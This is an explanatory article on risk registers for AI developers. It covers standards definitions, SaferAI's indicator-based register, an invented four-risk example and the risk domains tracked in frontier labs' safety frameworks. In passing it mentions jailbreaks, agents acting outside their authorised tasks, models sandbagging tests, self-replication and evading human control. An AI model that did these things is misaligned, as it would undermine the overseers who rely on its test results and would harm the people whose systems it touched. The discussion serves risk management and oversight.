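# Risk registers for AI developers: what they list, how they are kept current, and how they guide the choice of mitigations

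## What a risk register is

A risk register is a record of the risks an organisation has identified. It is usually a table or database with one entry per risk. An entry typically describes what might happen, how likely and how harmful it would be, what the organisation is doing about it and who is responsible for it. Construction firms, hospitals and oil companies have long kept risk registers. AI developers, the organisations that train AI models or build systems on them, can keep them too, though people who work on AI safety disagree about how much a register helps a developer find its worst risks and decide where to spend money and effort.

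The most familiar definition of a risk register is a "record of information about identified risks". It comes from Guide 73, a vocabulary that the International Organization for Standardization issued in 2009 (ISO, 2009), and a note there adds that some people say "risk log" instead. IADC Lexicon's *Risk Register*, a glossary page for the drilling industry, reproduces the wording. ISO 31073:2022, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), has since replaced the guide and has no entry for "risk register". The old definition still appears elsewhere, including in ISS's *регистар ризика*, a page in the Serbian standards institute's database of terms, where a note adds likelihood, consequences, treatments and owners to the register's contents.

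Other definitions in the IADC Lexicon differ. The International Association of Oil & Gas Producers defines a risk register as "a complete list of risks" for a company or project. ISO's standard on the integrity of oil and gas wells describes it as a tool for following up actions and closing them out. Guide 73 requires less than either, only a record of risks that somebody has already identified. An organisation can therefore meet the Guide 73 definition in full and still miss a risk that nobody has identified.

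### The basic terms

A small restaurant with a deep fryer can illustrate the terms. Its figures are invented, but the definitions follow the Bureau of Indian Standards text except where noted.

A *risk source* is something that, alone or with other things, can give rise to a risk. In the restaurant, it is a vat of hot oil over a gas flame, and the event to worry about is the oil catching fire. *Likelihood* is the chance of something happening, which people may express in words, as a probability or as a frequency. Suppose an unprotected fryer starts a serious fire once in twenty years, a chance of 1 in 20 each year. The *consequence* is the outcome, here a gutted building. ISO also counts good outcomes as consequences, but in a safety register the word means harm.

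A *mitigation* is any measure that lowers a risk's likelihood or consequence. Standards often say "control", which also covers measures that only keep a risk at its current level. A thermostat that cuts off the gas to a fryer lowers the likelihood of a fire, for example to 1 in 100 a year. A hood that sprays foam on burning oil lowers the consequence, from a lost building to a ruined fryer. Fire insurance does neither, but ISO counts it as a form of "risk treatment" because it shares the loss with somebody else. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a survey of unsolved problems in the field, uses the word "mitigation" in order to exclude transfer and acceptance, since neither reduces the harm to anyone.

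*Inherent risk* is the level of a risk before mitigations, and *residual risk* is the level after them. The restaurant's inherent risk of losing the building is 1 in 20 a year. With the thermostat fitted, the chance of a fire is 1 in 100 a year, and the hood fails in one fire out of ten, so the residual risk is 1/100 × 1/10, or 1 in 1,000 a year. ISO 31073 defines residual risk but not inherent risk. Inherent risk is harder to determine because nobody runs a kitchen without mitigations. Residual risk can include risks that nobody has identified, which the calculation omits.

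The *risk owner* is whoever is accountable for managing the risk and has the authority to do so. A cook who would be blamed for a fire but may not switch off the fryer on a busy night is not the risk owner. ISO defines *risk tolerance* as a readiness to bear the residual risk to achieve one's objectives. Readiness is hard to check, so a more useful statement of tolerance is a level that the risk must not exceed, ideally the probability of a given harm per year. If the restaurant will accept no more than a 1 in 500 chance per year of losing the building, the unprotected fryer is far outside its tolerance and the protected one is within it.

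### How the ISO 31000 process fills the register

Most organisations that keep registers follow some version of the process in ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the guidelines known as ISO 31000. ISO marked them for revision in October 2024. A companion guide, IEC 31010, covers techniques for assessing risk and has a short clause on registers. Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021) is an identical national edition of IEC 31010. Each step of the ISO 31000 process adds different information to the register.

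The organisation begins with context and criteria, deciding what the exercise covers, whose interests count and how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable. The restaurant might decide to cover the kitchen and the flats above it, and to adopt the limit of 1 in 500. These decisions go at the head of the register as a statement of scope, scales and tolerance, and every later rating depends on them.

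The entries come from risk identification, which means finding, recognising and describing risks. Each entry needs a short description of the event, its sources and its possible consequences. The IEC text in Standards Malaysia stresses the need to keep risks, risk sources and failing controls separate, since people readily confuse them. For example, "fryer fire" is a risk, "hot oil" is its source, and "broken thermostat" is the failure of a control. The thermostat failure should not get its own risk level, because the chance of it happening belongs in the rating of the fire.

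Analysis then adds the likelihood and consequence to the entry, along with the existing mitigations and a judgement of how well they work. This is also the time to flag dependencies between entries. For example, if one gas pipe feeds both the fryer and the oven, a leak affects two risks that the table lists separately.

In evaluation, the organisation compares the result with the criteria it set at the start. It then records in the register whether it has decided that the risk is tolerable or needs further treatment, and why. Without the reasons, a later reader cannot tell whether the decision still holds.

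The restaurant can treat the fire risk by no longer selling fried food, replacing the fryer with an oven, making a fire less likely or less damaging, sharing the loss with an insurer, or making an informed decision to accept the risk. The register records the chosen measure, who will carry it out, a deadline and often a budget. Once the hood is installed, it moves from the planned treatments to the current controls. Treatments can also create risks that may need their own entries, such as foam from a new hood getting into the food.

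Monitoring and review add new information to the entry, such as a thermostat that has begun to drift or a small fire that the hood put out. IEC recommends noting early warning signs in the register for this purpose. Accepted risks also stay under review, so their entries remain open.

The register belongs to the recording and reporting step, and managers can summarise it for senior leaders. Communication and consultation take place throughout all the other steps. In the restaurant, this is how the person writing the entry learns what the cooks know about the fryer. In practice, organisations repeat the steps and seldom follow them in strict order.

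### Where IEC 31010 places the register

IEC 31010, *Risk management* (2019), is a guide to choosing among risk assessment techniques, published jointly by the International Electrotechnical Commission and ISO. Jean Cross, who led the group of experts that maintains it, described it in ISO's *Understanding risk with newly updated International Standard* as a complement to ISO 31000 that details how to assess risk and the strengths and weaknesses of each technique. Annex B sorts its 42 entries into ten groups by the purpose each technique serves.

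| Clause | Purpose of the group | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| B.1 | Eliciting views from stakeholders and experts | Brainstorming, interviews, surveys |
| B.2 | Identifying risk | Checklists, scenario analysis |
| B.3 | Determining sources, causes and drivers | Fishbone diagrams, which branch from an effect to its possible causes |
| B.4 | Analysing controls | Bow tie diagrams, which set controls between an event and its causes and consequences |
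| B.5 | Understanding consequences and likelihood | Fault trees, event trees, Monte Carlo simulation |
| B.6 | Analysing dependencies and interactions | Causal mapping |
| B.7 | Providing a measure of risk | Value at risk, a measure of potential financial loss |
| B.8 | Evaluating the significance of risk | Pareto charts, risk indices |
| B.9 | Selecting between options | Cost/benefit analysis, decision trees |
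| B.10 | Recording and reporting | Risk registers, risk matrices |

Registers come at B.10.2, in the last group, next to the risk matrix, a grid that rates a risk by bands of likelihood and consequence. According to the clause on registers in Standards Malaysia, a register's inputs are generally the outputs of techniques from groups B.1 to B.4, plus records of past failures. A register therefore stores what other techniques have found. It cannot find a risk or estimate a probability, and the quality of an entry depends on the work behind it. The listed inputs leave out the B.5 techniques for working out likelihood and consequence, although every register is supposed to contain a statement about likelihood. They also leave out the B.9 techniques for choosing between options, so in IEC's scheme a developer needs a separate tool to pick the best mitigation.

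The 2019 edition of IEC 31010 replaced one from 2009 and is still current. The catalogue record for IEC (2019) shows that a review of the standard closed on 3 September 2024, and it lists no successor. A third edition does not seem to be in progress, because IEC TC 56, the committee responsible, lists upcoming editions for several of its other standards, including the one on fault tree analysis, but not for IEC 31010.

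### Registers and the documents around them

AI developers already produce a good deal of safety paperwork, and some of it looks like a register from a distance.

A model card is a short document describing one model's intended uses, limitations and test results. A system card does the same for a model together with the product around it. Developers usually write cards for outside readers and publish them around the time of release. A risk register covers the whole organisation, is mostly kept internal, and continues to change after a release. Cards and registers could inform each other, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers have adopted cards unevenly and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, which is information a register would need.

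An incident log lists events that have happened, whereas most entries in a risk register concern events that have not. The register's older name, "risk log", makes the two easy to confuse. CEN's *Security and resilience* (2025), the European edition of ISO's vocabulary for that field, defines an incident as an event that is, or could lead to, a disruption, loss, emergency, crisis or disaster, so near misses count. Incidents should still inform the register, because a near miss is evidence about a risk's likelihood.

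A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Critics can challenge its reasoning. A risk register can supply the list of dangers that a safety case has to address, but it draws no conclusion about whether the system is safe. A developer could fill in every field for every risk without arguing that the model is safe to release.

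### Why AI developers are an unusual case

Safety standards generally start from a product's intended use. A fryer has one, and a medical device has a few. A general-purpose AI model has countless uses, many of which its developer never planned, and what it can do depends on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it and what other companies build on it. The developer must also consider foreseeable misuse, and Ziosi and colleagues judge the methods for anticipating it immature. They also point out that existing AI risk standards, such as ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, mainly address narrow systems built for one task.

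A manufacturer can often assume that danger to the public begins when a product is sold, but an AI developer may face serious risks while it is still training and testing a model. A register opened at launch would miss these earlier risks. For example, a thief could steal the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), staff could rely on the model for internal work before anyone understands its faults, or the model could take harmful actions on real computers during a test.

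Whose harm a register counts depends on how it defines risk. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, and IEC likewise says that scales for consequences should connect directly to those objectives. Under this definition, harm to outsiders enters the register only if the developer has made avoiding it an objective, or if it would lead to a lawsuit or a loss of customers. A developer could follow the standard fully and still rank an embarrassing product failure above a small chance of mass casualties. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. Ziosi and colleagues prefer this definition for the content of frontier AI risk management, while keeping ISO 31000's sequence of steps. That seems the right choice for a register whose worst entries would mostly harm outsiders. The developer has to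 make this choice at the start, when it sets its criteria, because no later step will correct a wrong one.

IEC's techniques work best when a problem is moderately complex and some information exists, according to the text that Standards Malaysia adopted. For very novel issues with little experience to draw on, conventional analysis "might not be useful or meaningful", and IEC suggests combining several techniques to gain a partial understanding and then relying on judgement. Much of what worries people about the most capable models falls into this second category.

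Three views of risk registers recur in the debate. Some people think a developer should keep a single full register of every risk it can identify, from biased answers to help with building weapons, so that somebody is responsible for each. Others think it should concentrate on a short list of severe risks and tie each to a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards in place. Sceptics place little trust in registers of any form, because a tidy table can make managers overconfident and can take the place of action.

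## The case for one full register

The most developed argument for keeping every risk in one place comes from SaferAI, a French nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls for each developer to keep a "continuously up-to-date risk register" of all the risks it has identified, where any employee can look up each one's status.

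Under their proposal, a developer starts from the risks that researchers have already described. It may drop one only if scientists agree that the risk is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and it must write down why. Hillson (2000) writes in *Project risks*, an article for project managers, that an organisation takes any risk it has not identified "unconsciously and unawares". With a full list, the developer at least decides which risks to leave alone.

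A full register also lets a developer add up its risks. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as an aggregate level and compare it to a budget that the developer spends as it builds new capabilities. A company that wants a better coding model might allot more of this risk budget to cyberattacks and less to everything else. If the security, product and biology teams each keep a private list, nobody can tell whether the company has exceeded its total budget.

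Some problems only become visible when the entries are read together. Project guidance from the UK government warns that a pattern among individual risks can be a symptom of a larger one, and Hillson points out that a single response to a shared cause can reduce several risks at once. A common register may also help bad news reach the leadership, because it is harder to soften an entry that the whole company can read. Campos and colleagues worry that managers at each level have reasons to pass on only the good news, so that the leadership hears a small fraction of what it needs.

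A single register can be built from several smaller ones. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends a separate cybersecurity register for each important system, in a common format, which the organisation then merges into a register for the whole enterprise. A developer can also act before the list is complete. NIST's companion guide, *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), advises beginners to start with a limited number of top risks and to deal with extraordinary problems straight away. This gives some support to people who prefer a short list, though NIST treats the short list as a stage on the way to a full one.

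### The six fields in the SaferAI proposal

Campos and colleagues suggest that each entry include the risk owner, the risk level, the key risk indicators, the status of mitigations with their key control indicators, a mapping between the two kinds of indicator, and an action plan.

The risk owner should be a senior manager. A chief risk officer advises and challenges the owners but owns no risks, because people who make a decision are poorly placed to criticise it. A long register makes it harder to find enough owners, because a company has a limited number of senior managers and the UK government guidance cautions against giving one person a large number of risks.

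The risk level has two parts, inherent and residual, and both refer to the developer's riskiest model, so that a dangerous model isn't obscured by many harmless ones. The riskiest model may differ between the two, because a powerful model with strong safeguards can be safer than a weaker model with none. The entry should therefore name the model used for each part. NIST mostly asks for "current risk" instead of inherent risk, because inherent risk is hard to observe. An AI developer can get closer to the inherent level than most organisations, since it can test a model with the filters switched off.

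A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable sign of how large a risk is. Campos and colleagues consider the model's capability the most important KRI, measured, for example, by its score on hacking tasks. They also want developers to watch for signs outside the company, such as criminals making more use of language models.

A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable sign of how well mitigations work, and the proposal calls for three kinds. Containment KCIs concern access to the model, including theft, and can be a security level that an outside auditor has confirmed. Deployment KCIs concern misuse and accidents once people are using the model, such as the number of monthly interactions in which a user "jailbreaks" the model, or tricks it into ignoring its safeguards. Assurance KCIs concern positive evidence that a model capable of serious harm will not cause it. One possible measure is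 the share of a neural network's components that researchers can reverse-engineer accurately. As of early 2025, according to Campos and colleagues, nobody had demonstrated an assurance process that gives strong guarantees for large language models, so a developer would have to fill this part of the field with a research plan.

The action plan lists the steps for the short and medium term, with deadlines, responsibilities and resources. The six fields do not include a description of the risk.

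### How KRIs and KCIs work in pairs

The mapping field sets the SaferAI register apart from an ordinary one. It consists of if-then rules: if a KRI reaches a certain threshold, a KCI must reach one too. The rules are meant to keep the risk below the developer's tolerance as its models become more capable.

Some invented figures show the arithmetic. Suppose a model is good enough at hacking that, with no safeguards, there would be a 40% chance per year of criminals using it in a very costly attack. The developer tolerates a 10% chance. If the risk falls in proportion to the share of criminals that the safeguards stop, then

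residual risk = inherent risk × share of criminals who get past the safeguards

and the safeguards may let through at most a quarter of them, because 40% × 25% = 10%. Now suppose the next model is more skilled and the inherent risk doubles to 80%. The safeguards may then let through only an eighth, because 80% × 12.5% = 10%.

Fixing any two of tolerance, capability and safeguards therefore determines the third. Few mitigations exist for the gravest risks, so Campos and colleagues think that a developer, having set its tolerance, will more often have to limit the model's capability to suit its safeguards than choose safeguards to suit the model it wants. If it cannot meet the required KCI threshold, it must put development on hold.

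Their illustration, which they label fictional, uses Cybench, a set of hacking exercises for language models. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, the developer must maintain "security level 3", a grade of protection against theft of the model, to keep the yearly risk of more than $500 million in economic damage under 1%. (The published sentence has damage "below" $500 million, evidently a slip.) Protection against theft does not stop a criminal who opens an account and uses the model like any other customer, so a real entry for cyberattacks would also need a deployment KCI.

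The hard part is justifying the numbers. Campos and colleagues propose breaking an attack into steps and asking experts to estimate each one, for example in a Delphi survey, where experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's reasoning between rounds. The experts might decide what task a model must be able to complete to raise a gang's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage points. A test built from such tasks would have a real-world meaning that most benchmarks lack.

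Nobody can yet rigorously turn a risk tolerance into key risk indicators (KRIs) and key control indicators (KCIs). Campos and colleagues acknowledge that researchers lack a detailed understanding of how harms from frontier AI would unfold, and that current methods cannot demonstrate that a given KCI threshold keeps a risk within tolerance. KCIs also depend on evidence about how well mitigations work, which Ziosi and colleagues call "severely limited" for frontier AI. Some assessors have nonetheless adopted the idea. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) builds on the SaferAI proposal and includes the same requirement to turn tolerance into KRIs and KCIs.

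For now, a mapping is an organised expert guess, but it is still worth writing down early. Campos and colleagues want developers to set the thresholds before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to meet a release date. A manager who dislikes a test result will find it harder to move a threshold that has been in the register for six months.

### What other templates contain

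The IEC 31010 clause on registers (Standards Malaysia edition) gives a short list of usual contents and a longer list of optional ones. NIST's fixed template has twelve fields: identifier, priority, description, category, likelihood, impact, exposure rating (which combines likelihood and impact), response type, response cost, response description, owner and status.

| Information | IEC text in Standards Malaysia | NIST template | Campos and colleagues |
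|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the risk | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Sources or causes | Yes | Inside the description | Not listed |
| Likelihood and consequence | Yes | Yes, with a combined rating | Inherent and residual level |
| Current mitigations | Yes | No separate field | Yes, with KCIs |
| Planned mitigations | Optional | Yes, with type and cost | Action plan |
| Owner | Optional | Yes | Yes |
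| Priority | Optional | Yes | Not listed |
| Warning signs | Optional | No separate field | KRIs |
| Rules linking capability to safeguards | No | No | Yes |

The lists complement each other, and a developer could reasonably combine all three. The IEC list best describes the risk and where it comes from. NIST's template is the only one with a field for the cost of a response, which a developer needs to compare mitigations. The SaferAI list is the only one that commits the developer in advance to act when a measurement changes.

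### What an AI developer needs to add

Even the combined list leaves out information that matters for AI. Some of it appears in NIST's supplementary risk detail record, which has fields for the affected system, the source of the information, several dates and any dependencies. NIST leaves these details out of the register to keep it a readable summary. But for an AI developer, at least six items belong in the main entry, because a reader can easily misjudge the risk without them.

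The model version recorded in the register should cover the tools and safeguards as well as the model itself, because a test result applies only to what the testers used. Campos and colleagues note that better prompts, new software around a model or access to outside tools can significantly change what the model can do without further training.

AI risks can start before release, so each entry should show whether a risk already exists, during training or internal use, or will begin at release. The stage also affects which mitigations work. For example, a filter on customers' requests has no effect on a model that only staff can reach.

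A full register should record the **evidence for each rating and its date**, because "high risk" could rest on a month of expert testing or on a conversation in a meeting. The UK government template usefully records who raised a risk and when, but that date doesn't show how old the evidence is. A risk raised in 2024 may rest on a test from last week, or on nothing newer than 2024. How hard the testers tried also matters. Campos and colleagues want testers to match the effort a real attacker would make, because a half-hearted test makes a model look safer than it is.

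**Confidence.** Two entries can both show a 10% chance even though one estimate rests on years of incident data and the other on three people's opinions. NIST observes that organisations often record a range in the register, which gives the reader more information than a single figure.

Templates that follow ISO 31000's definition of risk can omit harm to people outside the company. In NIST's example of a customer data breach, the consequences are the cost of an investigation, compensation, specialists' fees, lost market share and fines. The customers' losses are included only to the extent that the company pays for them. Naming who is harmed makes it harder to leave their losses out of the total.

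AI risks can be strongly linked. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, so a theft makes several kinds of misuse more likely. Rating theft and misuse separately would leave out this link.

### Wording an entry

Many entries fail at the first field because they do not describe a risk. Hillson recommends describing each risk in a three-part sentence: as a result of a definite cause, an uncertain event may occur, which would lead to an effect on some objective. The verbs help keep the parts separate. Causes take "is" or "has", events take "may" or "might", and effects take "would". In the terms used here, the parts are the source, the event and the consequence.

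Consider three bad entries for the same AI risk:

- "Advanced hacking capabilities"
- "Jailbreaks"
- "Serious financial and reputational damage"

The first is a source of risk. The model either has the capability or it does not, so its probability is 100%, and Hillson warns that such entries will rank above genuine risks. The second is the failure of a mitigation, like the restaurant's broken thermostat. The third is a consequence. The damage happens only if something else happens first, so the owner has nothing to work on.

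A good version reads: "Because the model can find and exploit software flaws, criminals may use it to break into a large company's network, which would cost the company and its customers about $500 million."

Each part of this sentence has its own measurement. The KRI tracks the source, here hacking skill. The KCI tracks whatever stands between the source and the event, such as the filters. The loss estimate measures the consequence. Hillson thinks a simple register can list only the event, once people have used the full sentence to think the risk through. That may suit a building project, but a register with KRIs and KCIs needs all three parts, or readers cannot tell what the indicators are meant to measure.

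The developer should also decide how broad each entry will be before anyone starts rating the risks. According to the IEC text in Standards Malaysia, a risk's priority depends on how finely people divide it. A 10% chance of a major cyberattack looks serious, but if an analyst splits it into ten entries, one for each industry that criminals might attack, each has a chance of about 1% and may look small enough to ignore.

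### An invented register of four risks

The frontier developer and all the figures in the following register are invented. The figures are yearly, with current mitigations in place, and the losses include harm to outsiders. An "agent" in R3 is a model that carries out multi-step tasks by operating software.

| Entry | Source | Event | Consequence | Chance per year | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
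| R1 | The model can find and exploit flaws in software | Criminals use it in a cyberattack | Costs to the company attacked and its customers | 10% | $500 million |
| R2 | The model's weights are on servers that many staff can reach | Somebody steals the weights | Outsiders run the model without safeguards | 2% | $2 billion |
| R3 | Agents work with access to the internet | An agent acts outside its authorised task on other people's systems | Investigation and repair costs for the systems' owners | 90% (at least one incident) | $8 million in total |
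| R4 | People ask the model about their health, and it makes mistakes | Users follow harmful medical advice | Injuries and extra treatment | 70% | $60 million |

The full entry for R1 combines the SaferAI fields with the additions above. It uses the same arithmetic as the earlier example of paired indicators.

| Field | Entry for R1 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Description | Because the model can find and exploit flaws in software, criminals may use it to break into a large company's network, which would cost the company and its customers about $500 million |
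| Owner | Piet Janssen, head of deployment, who can suspend access to the model |
| Model version | Model B, second release, with web browsing and the ability to run code |
| Stage of the life cycle | In public use since September 2026 |
| Who is harmed | The company attacked, its customers and its suppliers |
| Tolerance | At most a 10% chance per year of an attack on this scale |
| Inherent level | 40% chance per year, $500 million loss |
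| Residual level | 10% chance per year, $500 million loss |
| KRI | The model completes 48 of 80 hacking tasks chosen by experts (60%) |
| Current mitigations | Training to refuse criminal requests; filters on requests and answers; identity checks on customers who want security tools |
| KCI | 4 of 16 hired test teams got past the safeguards within a week (25%) |
| KRI-to-KCI mapping | If the model completes 50% of the tasks, at most 25% of teams may succeed. If it completes 75%, at most 12.5% may succeed. Expected residual risk in both cases: 10% per year |
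| Evidence and its date | Expert survey on inherent risk, June 2026; hacking tasks, 2 November 2026; test teams, 13 November 2026 |
| Confidence | Low: few test teams, and an inherent level that rests on expert opinion |
| Linked risks | R2, because thieves could remove the safeguards; R3, because an agent can use the same hacking skills |
| Decision | Tolerable, with no margin |
| Action plan | Six engineers improve the filters until at most 2 of 16 teams succeed, by 31 March 2027. If the next model reaches 75% on the tasks before then, its development stops until they do |

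R1's residual level exactly matches the developer's tolerance, but it is estimated from only 16 teams, and without the confidence field the risk would look under control. If 4 of the 16 teams succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 52%. Multiplying by the inherent risk of 40% gives a residual risk of 3% to 21% per year, before allowing for any error in the 40%. The upper end is twice what the developer says it will tolerate. Hiring four times as many teams would roughly halve the width of the range, and Janssen might sensibly do that before declaring the risk tolerable.

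## The case for a short list tied to capability thresholds

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks rather than registers like the one above. Each framework names a few severe risk domains, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and ties safeguards to capability thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI issued the first ones in late 2023. A larger group promised to write their own at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and technology companies, and twelve companies had done so by the time SaferAI assessed them.

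The developers explain their reasons for a short list in the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so these reasons come from advocates of the approach. They say that many developers also have comprehensive policies for a broad range of AI risks, and that a safety framework adds further scrutiny for the few risks that conventional risk management may not handle. On this account, a short list supplements a full register, or something like one.

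### Which risks qualify

The Frontier Model Forum describes four features of a risk that belongs in a safety framework:

- **Heightened marginal risk.** The model makes the harm easier to cause than existing tools, such as search engines, already do.
- **Severity and scale.** The result could be severe harm to many people, or losses of tens of billions of dollars.
- **Credibility.** A believable path leads from the model to the harm, even if the harm is unlikely.
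- **Velocity and irreversibility.** The harm could happen at once or be impossible to undo, which leaves the developer little time to react.

Risks like these may call for a drastic response, such as halting a model's development, that would be out of proportion for most other risks. Sorting risks by severity also lets a company put its resources where the stakes are highest. The Forum adds that governments broadly agree about these dangers, whereas views of other AI harms vary more between cultures. It also points to precedents outside AI, such as the UK's National Risk Register, which reserves the word "catastrophic" for events that kill more than 1,000 people or cost tens of billions of pounds.

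In the invented register of four risks, harmful medical advice (R4) would not meet the test. It has a 70% chance of hurting people each year, but its $60 million loss consists of many separate injuries, and the developer can correct the model after the first complaints. The agents that stray onto other people's systems (R3), with a loss of $8 million, would not qualify either. The cyberattack in R1 would cost $500 million, also far below the Forum's level, but the hacking skill behind it would be on the list. Safety frameworks track a capability and the worst it might lead to, and the same skill could help somebody shut down a power grid. Frameworks usually treat the theft of a model's weights (R2) as a security failure, not as a separate domain. A company with only a short list would therefore measure hacking skill and guard its weights, but might have nobody responsible for the medical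 advice.

The Forum's members largely agree on three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour. The last includes models that pursue goals nobody gave them or that speed up AI research beyond anyone's ability to oversee it. Every member's framework covers at least two of the three.

### How a threshold works

Safety frameworks typically use two kinds of threshold in sequence. The first, which the Frontier Model Forum calls an *enabling capability threshold*, marks an ability that could make extreme harm possible if the developer released the model without extra safeguards. Meta's example is PhD-level proficiency in biology. A model that reaches this threshold must then meet an *acceptable development or deployment threshold*, the criteria for deciding whether the developer may release it or train it further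 with safeguards in place. The two thresholds work much like a KRI and a KCI in the SaferAI register, except that the second is usually a judgement rather than a number. OpenAI, for instance, asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

The main advantage of a short list tied to capability thresholds is that a developer doesn't have to build elaborate safeguards against an ability its models may not have for years, but has already decided what to do when the ability appears.

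OpenAI's framework has a threshold for hacking ability called Critical. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI acted on this threshold without waiting for proof that a model had reached it. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level of skill in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework obliged the company to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, and that OpenAI was pausing internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements.

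OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, reports that in response the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It estimates that monitoring took extra computing power equal to about a fifth of that used to run the monitored models.

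This is good evidence that a threshold can change what a developer does, though the threshold was only part of the reason. OpenAI also cited a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Until then, it had mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest, and not every training run in which a model used tools. A developer cannot tell from a list of dangerous capabilities which of its own activities to watch. OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

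Thresholds also need a baseline against which to measure added risk. A developer can fix the baseline at a certain date, or it can measure how much its model adds to what other models and tools already make possible. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful company while its rivals carry on with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". If ten companies each release a model that adds half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a major attack, each can call its own contribution negligible, although together they have added five points.

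Companies have settled this differently. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline to assess a model before safeguards. Meta counts only outcomes that nobody could have achieved with existing tools. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similar system without comparable protection. It must first confirm that relaxing them does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must publicly acknowledge the change. A full register would not solve the problem by itself, since each company's register would leave out the other companies' models.

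### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind track

The three companies' lists overlap, but they divide the risks differently and record different things. The details for Anthropic and Google DeepMind come from SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which quotes both policies at length.

| | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 |
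|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | At least two of the Forum's three, including CBRN | CBRN; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; "instrumental reasoning", which concerns models that might evade human control |
| Levels | High and Critical | Tiers, each with a stricter set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level | Mostly a single "critical capability level" per domain |
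| Main records | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | Capability Report and Safeguards Report | Safety cases, and a recommended security level for each threshold |
| Who decides | Company leaders, with advice from a Safety Advisory Group; a board committee can overrule them | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An "appropriate governance function" |

OpenAI has the most explicit rule for adding a domain. According to The Decoder, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls domains that meet all five conditions "Tracked Categories". Less understood dangers go into "Research Categories", for which the company is still developing tests. These dangers include models copying themselves without permission and "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly in tests.

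The Forum's four features do not include the condition that a danger be measurable. The condition makes practical sense, because nobody can apply a threshold without a test. But it also means that even a severe danger can stay off the main list because nobody has found a good way to measure it. Sandbagging is an awkward case, since a model that does it makes the measurement unreliable. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, uses similar reasoning to exclude nuclear risks and self-replication, on the grounds that the research on them is immature.

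OpenAI also dropped a domain, removing persuasion from the April 2025 version of its framework after tracking it in the first. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* described the update as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the clearer categories and the new attention to models that replicate themselves or evade safeguards, while others were worried. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

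A year later, OpenAI included manipulation again in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI published it on 28 May to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The new document covers four categories: cyberattacks, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI still calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than tests beforehand.

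The two OpenAI documents also define severe harm very differently. In the Preparedness Framework, it means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer document includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The $2 billion theft in the invented register would be severe under the newer definition but fall far short under the older one. The length of a short list therefore depends heavily on how much harm the developer counts as severe.

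For each domain, the public record consists mainly of a rating and the evidence behind it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still uses the three categories from April 2025 and has sections on tests, safeguards and threat models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, are rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities. Astra is also rated High for self-improvement, and Sol is below that level.

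These ratings describe what a model can do, but not the chance that somebody will be harmed, which a register entry should contain. OpenAI may come closer to such an entry internally. In its newer document, it reports that it estimates the probability and severity of harm for every category except manipulation. It also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. Any register would benefit from that last item.

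### NVIDIA's repository of hazards

Of the published frameworks, NVIDIA's comes closest to including a register. It describes a "comprehensive repository of potential hazards" that the company has "mapped to assets". With such a mapping, an engineer about to change a model could look up every hazard connected with it, and a manager could see which products share a hazard.

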